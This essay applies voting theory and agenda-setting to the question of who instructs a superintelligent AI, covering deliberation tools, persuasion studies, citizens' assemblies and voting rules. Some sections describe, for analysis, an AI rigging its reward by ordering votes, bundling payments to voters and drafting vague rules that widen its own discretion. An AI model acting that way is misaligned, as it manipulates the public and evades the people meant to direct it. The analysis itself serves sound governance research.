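For a larger group, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge the statements within clusters of ten tables, and then merge the ten results. This would make the process easier to check, but the seating could affect the result. If every stage followed its majority, just 216 people could decide the final statement, provided they sat six to a table at six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating would make that pattern very unlikely, and the machine gives minorities more weight than simple majority rule does.

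### A slate with a guarantee

Some groups disagree too much for one statement to represent them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) designed a process in which a language model writes a slate, a short list of statements meant to cover the range of opinion. The model has to predict how a given person would rate a given statement, and find which of all possible statements would best satisfy some part of a group, judged by the least satisfied member of that part.

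Suppose the process has to represent 100 people with five statements. It searches for the statement and group of 20 people for which the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds that statement to the slate, assigns it to those 20 people, and repeats the search among the people who remain until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that this process gives "balanced justified representation" if the model answers perfectly. In the example, this means that whenever 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at least, say, 5, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they rate at least 5. This is because the whole group was still available when the process first assigned a statement to any of its members, so it could have chosen 20 of them and the statement they all rate at least 5. It would have chosen something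 else only if everyone assigned in that round, including the group member, rated the statement they were assigned at least 5.

The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of, which no ordinary ballot can do. But it requires only that one person in the group of 20 be well represented. It does not apply to a group of 19, so whoever sets the number of statements on the slate decides how large a minority must be to qualify.

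In a trial, Fish and colleagues used the process to turn 100 Americans' opinions on abortion policy into five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". On a seven-point scale, the model's predicted ratings were off by just under one point on average.

Those errors break the original guarantee, which requires perfect answers from the model. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, proved an approximate version that weakens gradually as the errors grow. Their process also takes the length of statements into account. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, it would give the majority view nine-tenths of the space, because two statements of equal length would make opinion look evenly divided.

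Neither proof covers what happens to the slate afterwards. An organiser who put the five statements to a vote would still have to choose the voting rule, the order and the default.

### How much AI text moves opinion

An AI can also influence a vote when people wrote the options, because many voters now learn about the options from AI. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of Americans say they read AI-generated summaries of search results, though only about 10 per cent get news from chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters were using AI to research candidates and ballot measures before the midterm elections. In one case, Anthropic's Claude recommended voting for Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, over a rival on the city council.

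In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Each kind of summary moved people's attitudes towards its position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That would move someone in the middle of 100 people ranked by attitude past about ten of the others.

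The effect on support for public policies was less consistent. Summaries of harms moved support by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits moved it by 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no clear effect on policy support.

An AI's writing suggestions can also shift people's opinions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Some had help from an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences, which the researchers had told to favour one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale,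 even if they accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

Another study of writing with an opinionated AI, *Reactive Writers* (2026), found that people accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could judge only the ideas the AI had shown them, like voters choosing from a restricted set of options. Anyone who used an AI to help write a submission to a public consultation would be in the same position.

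The largest effects come from chatbots that argue for a side. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reviewed two sets of experiments. In one, short conversations before the 2024 US presidential election moved support for a candidate by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Smithsonian magazine reports an average shift of roughly 10 to 14 points, though Scientific American notes that only 500 people took part. Most Americans had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, but probably far fewer had thought about psychedelics, and rules for a superintelligent AI would also be unfamiliar.

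In the other set, which had nearly 77,000 participants, the most persuasive chatbot moved people by 16 points on average. The changes that made it more persuasive also made it less accurate. Vargiu and Nai point out that people in real campaigns hear competing messages and can ignore a chatbot, so these figures probably overstate the effect a chatbot would have in an election.

A chatbot that takes no side seems to influence people much less. For *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 California voters before the November 2024 referendums and gave them either the official voter guide or a chatbot that answered only from that guide. The chatbot's users were 18 per cent more accurate on in-depth questions, and about half as likely to be very confident of a wrong answer. A week later, the two groups did equally well on a quiz without either aid. The chatbot had no clear effect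 on how people voted, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. The guide prints arguments from both sides, and the organisers fixed its contents before anyone used the chatbot.

### Choosing whom to ask

In all these experiments, people had chosen the AI's task. A further problem arises if an AI has to learn its task by asking people, and can choose whom or what to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses such agents mathematically. A reward function assigns a score to everything that might happen, and the agent tries to get the highest score. In the paper's model, the agent learns which reward function it should have while already trying to score well.

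A learning process is "riggable" if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to end up with. It is "influenceable" if the goal depends on what the agent does and not only on facts about the world. Every riggable process is influenceable, but the reverse is not always true.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The child will ask only one parent and treat the answer as final. Success as a banker is easier and scores 10, while success as a doctor scores 1.

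| What the child knows | What the choice of parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on which career | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | It may change the answer, but the child cannot tell in which direction | Influenceable but not riggable |
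| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | It fixes the answer | Riggable |

In the last case, the child asks the mother and becomes a banker. The child already knew how each parent would answer, so asking taught the child nothing. The choice of which parent to ask decided the career.

An agent will even accept a loss to rig the process. Suppose visiting the mother takes 2 points off the child's score, whichever career the child then follows, while asking the father takes off nothing. The child still visits the mother, because 10 − 2 is more than 1. Yet the trip leaves the child 2 points worse off by either the banker's standard or the doctor's.

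A process can also be dangerous without being riggable. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to make that side win. Before the toss, the program can swap the two goals. Each goal remains equally likely, so the swap does not rig the process. But the program makes the swap because it will then be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

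The definitions from Armstrong and colleagues, who do not discuss elections, also apply to the three voters whose preferences among the world assembly, national control and the ten-year switch-off form a cycle. Suppose the AI schedules the votes and its designers score it on how completely it carries out the winning policy. It scores 10 for staying switched off, which is easy, 6 for serving a single assembly, and 3 for obeying rival governments.

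If people vote sincerely and the AI knows their rankings, it will first hold a vote between the world assembly and national control. The world assembly wins that vote and then loses to the switch-off. The AI has no opinion about who should govern it, but it has chosen its own instructions by ordering the questions, so the process can be rigged.

If the voters had a Condorcet winner instead of a cycle, their preferences would settle the result whatever the order of the votes, so the AI would find the process uninfluenceable by reordering. It could still rig the result if it were free to leave the winner off the ballot.

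Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Whatever the agent actually does, it adopts the goal it would have learned if it had followed a particular policy. The child, for example, could obey whatever the father would have said if asked. The child can then no longer gain by choosing to ask the mother, but someone has already decided that the father's answer is the one that counts.

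### A superintelligence as agenda setter

Theorems about committees identify the conditions under which an agenda setter gets the outcome it wants. No published theorem covers a superintelligence that puts questions to humanity, but we can reasonably infer that a superintelligence would meet those conditions better than any committee chair has.

One condition of agenda-setting power is knowing what voters will accept. Two-fifths of the Oregon superintendents lost their first referendum because they knew this only roughly. AI can already predict people's reactions to a policy. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a model used interviews with 90 Americans to predict their positions on two policies with 82 per cent accuracy. Students could then redraft a policy and see how the predicted support changed. The researchers did not check the predictions for the redrafted policies, which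 are the ones an agenda setter would need.

An AI can forecast a vote very accurately even when its predictions about individual voters are imperfect. If its errors are independent and it knows how often it errs in each direction, its forecast for a million voters will usually be within about 0.1 percentage points of the result. Errors with a shared cause don't cancel out. For example, an AI that underestimated how much people resent losing a veto would be wrong about millions of them in the same direction.

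Another condition is the ability to choose each question after seeing the last answer. Bostrom's genie, which carries out one command and then waits for the next, would do this every time. Ali and colleagues found that an agenda setter with this real-time control can get outcomes that no agenda announced in advance could reach, even when every voter thinks ahead.

A huge, evenly spread electorate slows an agenda setter down, because its yolk is tiny and each vote can move policy outwards by at most twice the yolk's radius. If that radius were a thousandth of the distance the agenda setter wanted to move policy, it would take at least 500 votes. No population would turn out that often, but predicted votes might replace real ones. The Habermas Machine already counts predicted votes, and an AI with permission to act on such predictions could hold 500 votes before anybody noticed where policy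 was heading.

The third condition is the ability to bundle benefits into proposals. Ali and colleagues showed that an agenda setter who can redistribute money needs only three rounds under simple majority rule, however many voters there are. A human committee could not draft a separate payment for each of several billion people, but an AI could, and it could also offer benefits such as medical treatment. A small yolk is no protection in this kind of vote, because every person's share is a separate issue.

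The voters in that model will take everything from a third of the population in return for a cent, and real people might not. The result also depends on a known last round and an agenda setter who alone can make proposals. Designers could set up the process so that neither condition holds for the AI.

Voters could have AI advisers too, but better advice does not always help. In Ali and colleagues' four-policy example, the voters ended up with a policy they all liked less than the default even though all three thought ahead. They had no way to bind themselves to reject every proposal. AI advisers that could make binding promises to one another on the voters' behalf might give them one.

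### Would a neutral AI steer?

The agenda setters in these theorems all have a preferred outcome. An AI with no preference would have no reason to steer the votes, which is probably the best objection to the argument. But it would still have to choose which vote to hold first, and in the three-policy cycle each opening vote leads to a different policy. Choosing the opening vote by lot would favour nobody, but the policy humanity ended up with would then depend on chance.

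It is also hard to build an AI whose aims don't affect the questions it drafts. The AI in the scheduling example had no preference among the three policies themselves. It steered the choice because its designers rewarded it for carrying out instructions well, and some instructions were easier to carry out than others. A system trained to win people's approval has a different bias. Suppose 60 per cent of people would endorse "The AI must ask before it acts in an emergency", while 90 per cent would endorse "The AI must act responsibly in an emergency". A drafter that maximises endorsement chooses the second wording, which leaves the AI free to decide what counts as responsible.

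Tessler and colleagues recognise this danger, warning that a machine optimised for endorsement in very large groups might write bland statements with little content. Others object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

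An AI drafter could also find a compromise that nobody had proposed, a possibility that the theorems about agenda setters mostly ignore. Fish and colleagues give the example of the Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose an intermediate option that might have had wider support.

A new option could help the 100 delegates a lot, since their preferences among two kinds of world assembly and national control formed a cycle. Suppose an AI proposes an assembly that can act only when the countries in favour are a majority and contain most of the world's people. Delegates from populous countries and delegates from small ones would both rank this second, after their own favourite. The opponents of any assembly would still prefer national control, but they would rank this above the other two assemblies because it would be the least able to act.

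| The new proposal against | Who supports the new proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly with one vote per country | Populous countries and opponents | 75 to 25 |
| Assembly with votes by population | Small countries and opponents | 65 to 35 |
| National control | Populous and small countries | 60 to 40 |

The new proposal is a Condorcet winner. If delegates vote sincerely between two options at a time, it wins whatever the order of the votes, so the AI has reduced its own power over the result by adding it. A human might have thought of this compromise, but there could be many others on a subject as complicated as the control of an AI. The same ability would let an AI that was trying to steer the result invent a killer amendment, and delegates could not tell from the quality of the drafting whether it was doing so. An AI could also leave out a good compromise it had found.

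### Asking what people would want

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, seems to avoid these problems by removing the ballot. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. The proposal was meant partly to stop the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else.

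The proposal would solve part of the problem that Armstrong and colleagues describe. If facts about people as they are today determine what they would want, the AI cannot change its goal by asking one person instead of another. But if the AI extrapolates from people as they will be in ten years, it can spend those years influencing them, and an AI rewarded for satisfying their wishes would have a reason to make those wishes easy to satisfy.

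Even with a fixed date, somebody has to specify the extrapolation, because the facts about people do not say how to turn them into a goal. The specification would have to settle much of what an agenda setter settles in a vote:

- Whose wishes count, including those of children and people not yet born.
- What people learn, and in what order. A person who first imagines centuries of peace under a world assembly may judge national independence differently from one who first imagines a world dictatorship.
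- How the AI combines wishes that differ. Better information need not remove a majority cycle, since people may disagree about what matters as well as about the facts.
- What the AI does when wishes conflict. Holding back keeps the status quo, which suits some people better than others.

Some of these choices may turn out not to matter. If a person would reach the same view whatever order the arguments came in, whoever sets the order has no influence over that person. In James Druckman's study, framing effects largely vanished among participants who had read both descriptions of a problem, but the study tested only one simple choice. Nobody knows whether people would also converge after learning everything relevant about the future of humanity.

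Coherent extrapolated volition therefore lets whoever writes the specification set the question. How much power that gives them depends on what they can foresee. McKelvey's agenda setter had to know the voters' preferences to plan a sequence of votes, and designers who cannot predict what an extrapolated humanity would want have much less power. They might choose a rule because it seems fair, without knowing whom it favours.

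But they would have a superintelligence, or something close to one, and could ask it what each version of the specification would produce. If they compared 20 versions and installed the one whose result they liked best, they would be choosing the result, and everyone else would hear only that the AI was doing what humanity would want.

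## Can control of the question be shared or limited?

Designers can compare 20 specifications and install their favourite only because nobody else may add a version, choose between them or reopen the choice later. Democracies have tried several ways to limit this kind of control, each of which takes some powers away from the agenda setter and leaves others in place.

### Letting voters propose

Swiss citizens have been able to propose specific amendments to their constitution since 1891. A campaign now needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Its amendment then goes to a national vote, where it must win a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. Voters approve only about one initiative in ten, but this rate understates the influence of initiatives, because campaigners sometimes withdraw one after parliament gives them part of what they wanted.

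An initiative breaks the agenda setter's monopoly over the topic and the option set, but the agenda setter keeps more power when petitioning is harder. In the earlier referendum on how many of 20 fields an AI may manage without asking, the default was 2, the median voter wanted 10 and the agenda setter could get 18. If anyone could add a rival proposal without effort, somebody would propose 10, and it would beat 18 head-to-head. But collecting signatures takes work. If people who want 10 fields find a petition as unwelcome as being three fields away from their ideal, they will accept 13, so the agenda setter will propose 13.

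The rules for combining rival proposals matter too. The Swiss parliament may answer an initiative with a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Until 1987, voters could approve either proposal but not both, and each needed more than half of the votes. If 60 per cent of voters wanted change but split evenly between the two versions, both failed. Voters can now approve both and say which they prefer if both pass, so parliament can no longer preserve the status quo just by splitting the vote for change.

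Organisations with a great deal of money can also use initiatives to put their own questions to voters. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies wrote California's Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as contractors instead of employees, and spent about $200 million on it. It passed with almost 59 per cent of the vote. The law is hard to change because the measure also required a seven-eighths majority in each house of the state legislature to amend it.

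However, money is more reliable for getting an initiative onto the ballot than for getting it passed. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that American business groups were better at blocking initiatives than at passing their own, while citizens' groups had more success in passing theirs.

A global initiative would favour large organisations more strongly. Switzerland requires signatures from about 1.8 per cent of the electorate, and the same share of five billion adults would be 90 million people. Few campaigns could collect that many signatures, but an AI company with a billion users might do it by showing them a message.

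The European Union has a weaker version. If a million citizens from at least seven countries sign a proposal, the European Commission must reply to it. The Commission rejects proposals outside its powers before anyone can sign them. Citizens can force the Commission to discuss a topic this way, but it may decline to act, and it still decides which laws to propose.

### A council chosen by lot

In the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people often called East Belgium, a permanent Citizens' Council chooses the topics for citizen deliberation. The region's parliament voted unanimously to create the Council in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and do not have to campaign for the role. Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps describe the system in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (2022).

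The Council chooses a topic and convenes a separate citizens' assembly, also chosen by lot, to discuss it and make recommendations. Members of the public can suggest a topic if they collect 100 signatures, and the government and the parties in parliament can suggest topics too. Early assemblies dealt with nursing care, inclusive education and housing. Parliament has to discuss the recommendations with assembly members and give reasons if it rejects any.

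Because the two bodies are separate, the people who pick the topic do not write the answer. The Council draws its later members from people who have already sat in an assembly, so they know what it is like to be given someone else's question. They also have no election to win. However, most people invited to such bodies decline, and those who accept may care more about politics than their neighbours.

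Parliament still decides whether to carry out the recommendations, and it can change the law that created the Council. The topics must also fall within the regional government's powers. East Belgium's citizens have less power than the members Dahl describes, who have final control of the agenda.

A public body may also take its own topics more seriously than those that citizens add. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014, received eight topics from parliament and could add others after finishing those. One of parliament's topics, same-sex marriage, led to a referendum in 2015. The Convention added two topics, parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights, and neither led to a referendum in the years that followed.

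Size would be a problem for a world version of East Belgium's council. A random draw of 24 people from humanity would include about four from India and four from China, and most countries would have nobody. Keeping East Belgium's ratio of members to inhabitants would require 2.4 million members. A global council would probably have to be a few hundred people, supported by regional bodies that could send it topics.

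### Who would ask humanity about AI?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the companies building the most advanced AI should control their pace. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued that agreement among chief executives would not stop the race. Each company and government might prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but only if it could trust the others to slow down too.

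Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness every side believes. The companies have promised access to outside evaluators, but they hire those evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. An evaluator can then report that a company has kept to its own definition of danger, even if no one else had a say in that definition. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

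Such an assembly would take control of the wording and the options away from the organisations with most to gain from it. Whoever convened the assembly would still choose its topic. Members asked to set the pace of AI development could presumably choose to halt it, but they might be unable to ask who should own the systems unless they had the right to widen their remit.

Landemore's fuller plan begins with the companies themselves. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed three stages:

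- Within months, the largest AI companies would use their chatbots to consult people around the world and produce a draft constitution for AI.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

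The broad opening questions would include what people want the technology to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. These give people far more room to respond than ranking four answers does. Landemore turns to the companies because nobody else can reach so many people quickly, but suggests that the United Nations convene the final assembly to keep the companies from controlling a process they started.

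Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers have values of their own. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with the World Values Survey and found that they tend to express a narrower range of moral views than people around the world do. Having several models debate the draft would leave a record of the positions they gave up, but a few companies would still control all the models. Landemore also suggests reporting results by region, which would keep real disagreements visible.

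The order of the stages is another difficulty, because if the global assembly meets late or cannot agree, the draft that the companies' models wrote remains the only text. Landemore intends it as an imperfect starting point that slower discussion will replace. In agenda-setting terms, however, it is the default, and its authors will have influenced every later stage. The final constitution would have no legal force, so governments and companies could ignore it, though their reputations would suffer somewhat.

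Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public participation in decisions about data and AI, has set out other ways to organise global deliberation, including a citizens' review of international AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, and local dialogues across many countries. These would put different people in charge of the agenda. Citizens who review a summit or report start from topics that governments or scientists chose, whereas the hosts of local dialogues can start from their community's concerns. Somebody then has to combine the results of the local dialogues.

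Connected by Data is also the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance. The campaign published recommendations for the United Nations' next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. An assembly attached to that dialogue would have a way to reach governments, but governments could more easily limit its remit.

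Tang (2026), in *Democratization*, prefers to start from harms that people are already experiencing and objects to a universal, top-down list of AI risks. Taiwan tried this approach in 2024, when fraudsters were using deepfakes in online advertisements. As Tang describes it, the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what people should do together about the problem. It then selected 447 people who statistically matched the population and seated them at virtual tables of about ten. An idea could advance only if its supporter convinced everyone else at the table. The assembly met in March, and parliament had passed the resulting laws by July.

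The government chose the subject, but the public proposed the options, and the table rule filtered them. If half the population supports an idea and nobody changes their mind, the chance that nine random people all support it is one in 512. Even if the idea were raised at all 44 tables, it would have an 8 per cent chance of getting through at any of them. An idea with 80 per cent support would almost certainly get through at one table or more. Discussion is supposed to change minds, so the real figures would differ, but the rule favours ideas that few people strongly oppose. A rule that worked well when the subject was fraud might produce very few proposals on a question that divides people, such as whether AI development should stop.

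According to Tang, Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk and consults people harmed by that kind of system. This gives people who understand a harm a direct say, but whoever defines the categories decides which harms get an assembly, and there are no victims to consult about harms that have not yet happened.

*World Citizen Assembly about AI Announcement* raises a related worry with the example of an imaginary assembly on the environment in the early 1970s. The assembly might have concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, and people might later have treated that conclusion as settled. The post predicts that if organisers left the agenda open, AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. Briefing everyone about extreme risks would solve that, but it would give the briefing's writers a large influence over what the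 assembly discusses.

In a conversation with OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang suggested that a global process combine online agenda-setting with regional and global assemblies. No single organiser would then control both the topics and the discussion, but a concern shared by a few countries could still disappear when the regional results were merged.

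Even an independent assembly has little control over the question if it may only choose among other people's drafts. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposed council of 100 people from across a country who would select three constitutions for AI. Frontier AI companies would supply some of the candidates, and the council would have no way to add its own. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials.

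Assemblies are also unsuitable for some questions. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* argues that they can set norms about safety and responsibility in advance, but are poorly placed to diagnose a technical failure or choose an emergency response. Emergencies often require speed, and sharing the technical details could be dangerous. Somebody else would need the power to act first. An assembly could limit that power beforehand by deciding what counts as an emergency and how soon the measures expire.

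### Rules that ignore order and duplicates

Another remedy keeps the agenda setter but removes some of the ways they can influence the result. If everybody ranks all the options at once, there is no order of votes to manipulate. The rankings also contain every head-to-head result, including the many that a normal parliamentary sequence never tests. If the counting rule always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, that option cannot lose because of an early vote.

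An organiser can still add duplicate options when voters rank everything at once. Options are "clones" if no voter ranks anything else between them. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the concept of independence of clones in 1987. Under a rule with this property, adding another copy of an option neither helps nor harms options that differ from it.

Of the 100 delegates deciding who instructs an AI, 40 ranked national control first, 35 an assembly with votes by population, and 25 an assembly with one vote per country. If the option with the most first preferences won, national control would win. Adding a second version of national control could split its support into 20 and 20, and the population-based assembly would then win with 35. Under the Borda count, adding a similar option can instead help the original, as the business school's drinks list showed.

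A clone-independent rule still has to resolve a majority cycle. Tideman's own method, ranked pairs, accepts the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and ignores any that would complete a cycle. The population-based assembly beats the original one by 50 votes, national control beats the population-based assembly by 30, and the original assembly beats national control by 20. Ranked pairs ignores the last result and chooses national control.

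Maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, choose the winner by chance instead. The rule sets each option's probability so that, against any fixed rival, on average at least as many voters prefer the drawn option as prefer the rival. A Condorcet winner gets 100 per cent. In a three-way cycle where every majority is the same size, each option gets one-third. Any rival is then equally likely to face the option it beats, the option that beats it, or itself.

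When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, each option's chance is proportional to the majority in the contest between the other two. National control therefore gets a 50% chance, the original assembly 30% and the population-based assembly 20%. As a check, the original assembly's 20-vote lead over national control times 0.5 is 10, and its 50-vote deficit against the population-based assembly times 0.2 is also 10, so the two cancel out.

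| Options on the ballot | One vote per country | Votes by population | National control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 100% | not offered | 0% |
| All three | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| All three, with a copy of national control | 30% | 20% | 50% in total |

The bottom row shows that adding a clone changes nothing for the other options. Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2016) that maximal lotteries are essentially the only method that treats clones consistently and also respects agreement between electorates. Respecting agreement means that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, they would also choose it when voting together.

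But the table also shows that adding a real option can change the outcome. Sixty delegates prefer the original assembly to national control whether or not the population-based assembly is available. When the opponents add that option, the chance of national control rises from zero to 50 per cent. Under ranked pairs, it would rise to 100 per cent. These rules remove the amendment's procedural advantage, but the opponents still benefit from inventing it.

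Under Arrow's "independence" condition, a group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, so an organiser can't change it by adding or removing other options. But by Arrow's theorem, no democratic method can meet this condition without giving up another of his requirements. An organiser who can't gain from reordering options or adding copies of them can therefore still gain from choosing which distinct options people see.

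Drawing one voter at random and adopting that person's favourite would prevent this particular gain. National control would have a 40 per cent chance both before and after the amendment, because a new option can only take first preferences away from the others. However, the voter drawn might want a catastrophe, and even a tiny chance of that would be hard to accept if the AI were very powerful.

Maximal lotteries carry less of that danger, since an option that everybody ranks below another gets no chance. They still leave some important decisions to luck. A group that makes many decisions may accept an unlucky draw because it will probably do better next time, but a lottery over an AI's permanent goal would happen only once. People would also have to trust whoever ran the draw.

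Nobody can rank thousands of options, so organisers would have to shortlist them or let software predict the rankings, which gives organisers back some of the power the voting rule took away.

### Binding the agenda setter

Some safeguards let one body write the question but limit what it may do. Many American states and Switzerland require an initiative to deal with a single subject. This stops an agenda setter from winning a majority for almost any proposal by bundling it with other issues or payments.

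Judges then have to decide what counts as a single subject. In *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen found that in American states where courts enforced the rule aggressively, judges upheld 83 per cent of initiatives whose policy their party would probably favour, but only 42 per cent of those it would probably oppose. Party made much less difference in states with more restrained courts. Strict enforcement can therefore move power from the drafter to the judge.

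Separating issues can also produce a package that nobody wants. For example, three voters might each be willing to let an AI run two of a country's three most important services, but not all three, because they fear depending on it too much.

| | Power grid | Hospitals | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Voter 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 |

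The AI gets all three services. Single-subject votes would need either a further vote on the whole package or a limit on the AI's total powers that voters approved beforehand.

Independent testing, as done by Britain's Electoral Commission, can catch confusing or leading wording. Choosing the default, which is what happens if the proposal fails, gives an organiser more power than choosing the wording. A rule that fixes the default before anyone drafts the proposal would remove that power, as Oregon's "safety net" for school budgets did. The ballot should then state the default in full, including anything officials could do the day after the proposal fails. In a vote on instructions to an AI, a good default would let essential services continue without giving the organiser anything new.

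A right to reopen decisions removes the final deadline that made voters give in to an agenda setter in several of the earlier models. But both sides need that right. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 by 53.4 per cent. The government obtained guarantees on matters such as tax and military neutrality and asked again in October 2009, when 67.1 per cent voted yes. The guarantees gave people a reason to change their minds. Still, opponents had no right to reopen the yes as the government had reopened the no.

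A fairer rule would let the same number of signatures reopen either result after the same interval. This would not help if an AI carried out the decision irreversibly before the interval ended, so a second rule would have to limit what the AI may do in the meantime. An organiser would, however, have an obvious reason to call an irreversible step reversible.

### Should any option be off the ballot?

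These remedies mostly give people more freedom to decide what they vote on, and they might choose some terrible things. In a mild example from Switzerland in 2009, 57.5 per cent of voters approved an initiative to ban the construction of minarets, against the recommendation of the government and parliament. Parliament would not have proposed the ban, but because Switzerland allows initiatives, it could not keep the question from the voters.

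Barbara Gamble found in *Putting Civil Rights to a Popular Vote* (1997) that American voters had approved more than three-quarters of measures restricting minority rights, but only about a third of all initiatives and popular referendums. Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied in 1998 that these restrictive measures did better in small communities than in whole states. If larger electorates are usually more diverse and therefore more tolerant, a vote of all humanity might be safer than a local one. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because no state electorate has ever been able to instruct a superintelligence.

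In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg calls an AI that must carry out any Condorcet winner a "Condorcet AI". Such an AI would be dangerous if, hypothetically, 51 per cent of people mildly wanted to hurt everyone else. Letting voters propose options, protecting the vote from clones and removing the agenda setter would all make it easier for that majority to get what it wants, because control of the agenda is one of the few remaining obstacles.

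Giving everyone a veto over anything that makes them worse off would rule out every action. Cederborg has suggested a narrower rule, under which each person would have meaningful influence over whether an AI adopts preferences about that person. The 49 per cent could then resist the majority's wish to hurt them, but could not block a policy merely because they preferred another.

Deciding which preferences are about whom is difficult, and whoever decides gets part of the agenda setter's power. A wish to torture somebody is clearly about the victim, but a wish for a world assembly is about how other people will be governed, so supporters of national control could claim influence over it.

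That is a reason to keep the filter narrow and set it early. People who write a rule excluding torture before anyone knows what will be proposed have little opportunity to favor a side, while a committee that can remove "harmful" options after seeing the polls has much more. Switzerland's parliament can invalidate an initiative that breaks the most basic rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide and torture. The minaret ban passed that test, so a narrow filter protects people from the worst harms but not from others.

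Publishing every excluded option, with the reason, would help outsiders judge whether it was excluded to protect people or to benefit those who excluded it. An independent court could hear appeals, and a large majority could change the list for future decisions. But that majority could also remove a minority's protection, which is why some constitutions make a few rights unamendable. This deliberately takes those matters away from later voters, which may be right when the alternative is letting a powerful AI carry out a massacre.

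### Who sets the rules for setting the agenda?

Each remedy needs its own rules. Somebody has to decide how many signatures an initiative needs, how to select a council, which voting method to use and which options to exclude. If a vote decides these matters, somebody has to organise that vote too, and the problem seems to repeat endlessly.

Voting on the rules can recreate the cycle among the options, as it would for the 100 delegates. They had three possible rules for handling amendments, and each led to a different winner. If the delegates can predict this, they will rank the rules as they rank the results. The rule that produces the population-based assembly then beats the rule that produces the original one, which beats the rule that produces national control, which beats the first rule.

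Semih Koray proved a general result of this kind in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000). He asked which voting rules would always choose themselves if people used them to pick a voting rule and judged each rule by the result it would produce. Among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship passes this test, so any democratic rule of this type can choose a different rule over itself.

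But a rule can be useful without winning every possible contest. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree more easily on general rules when they do not know how the rules will affect them. If the delegates had to choose one procedure for their next hundred motions, each would expect to be a reformer on some and an opponent on others, so they would have much less reason to choose a procedure that favoured national control and more reason to choose one that usually worked well for everybody.

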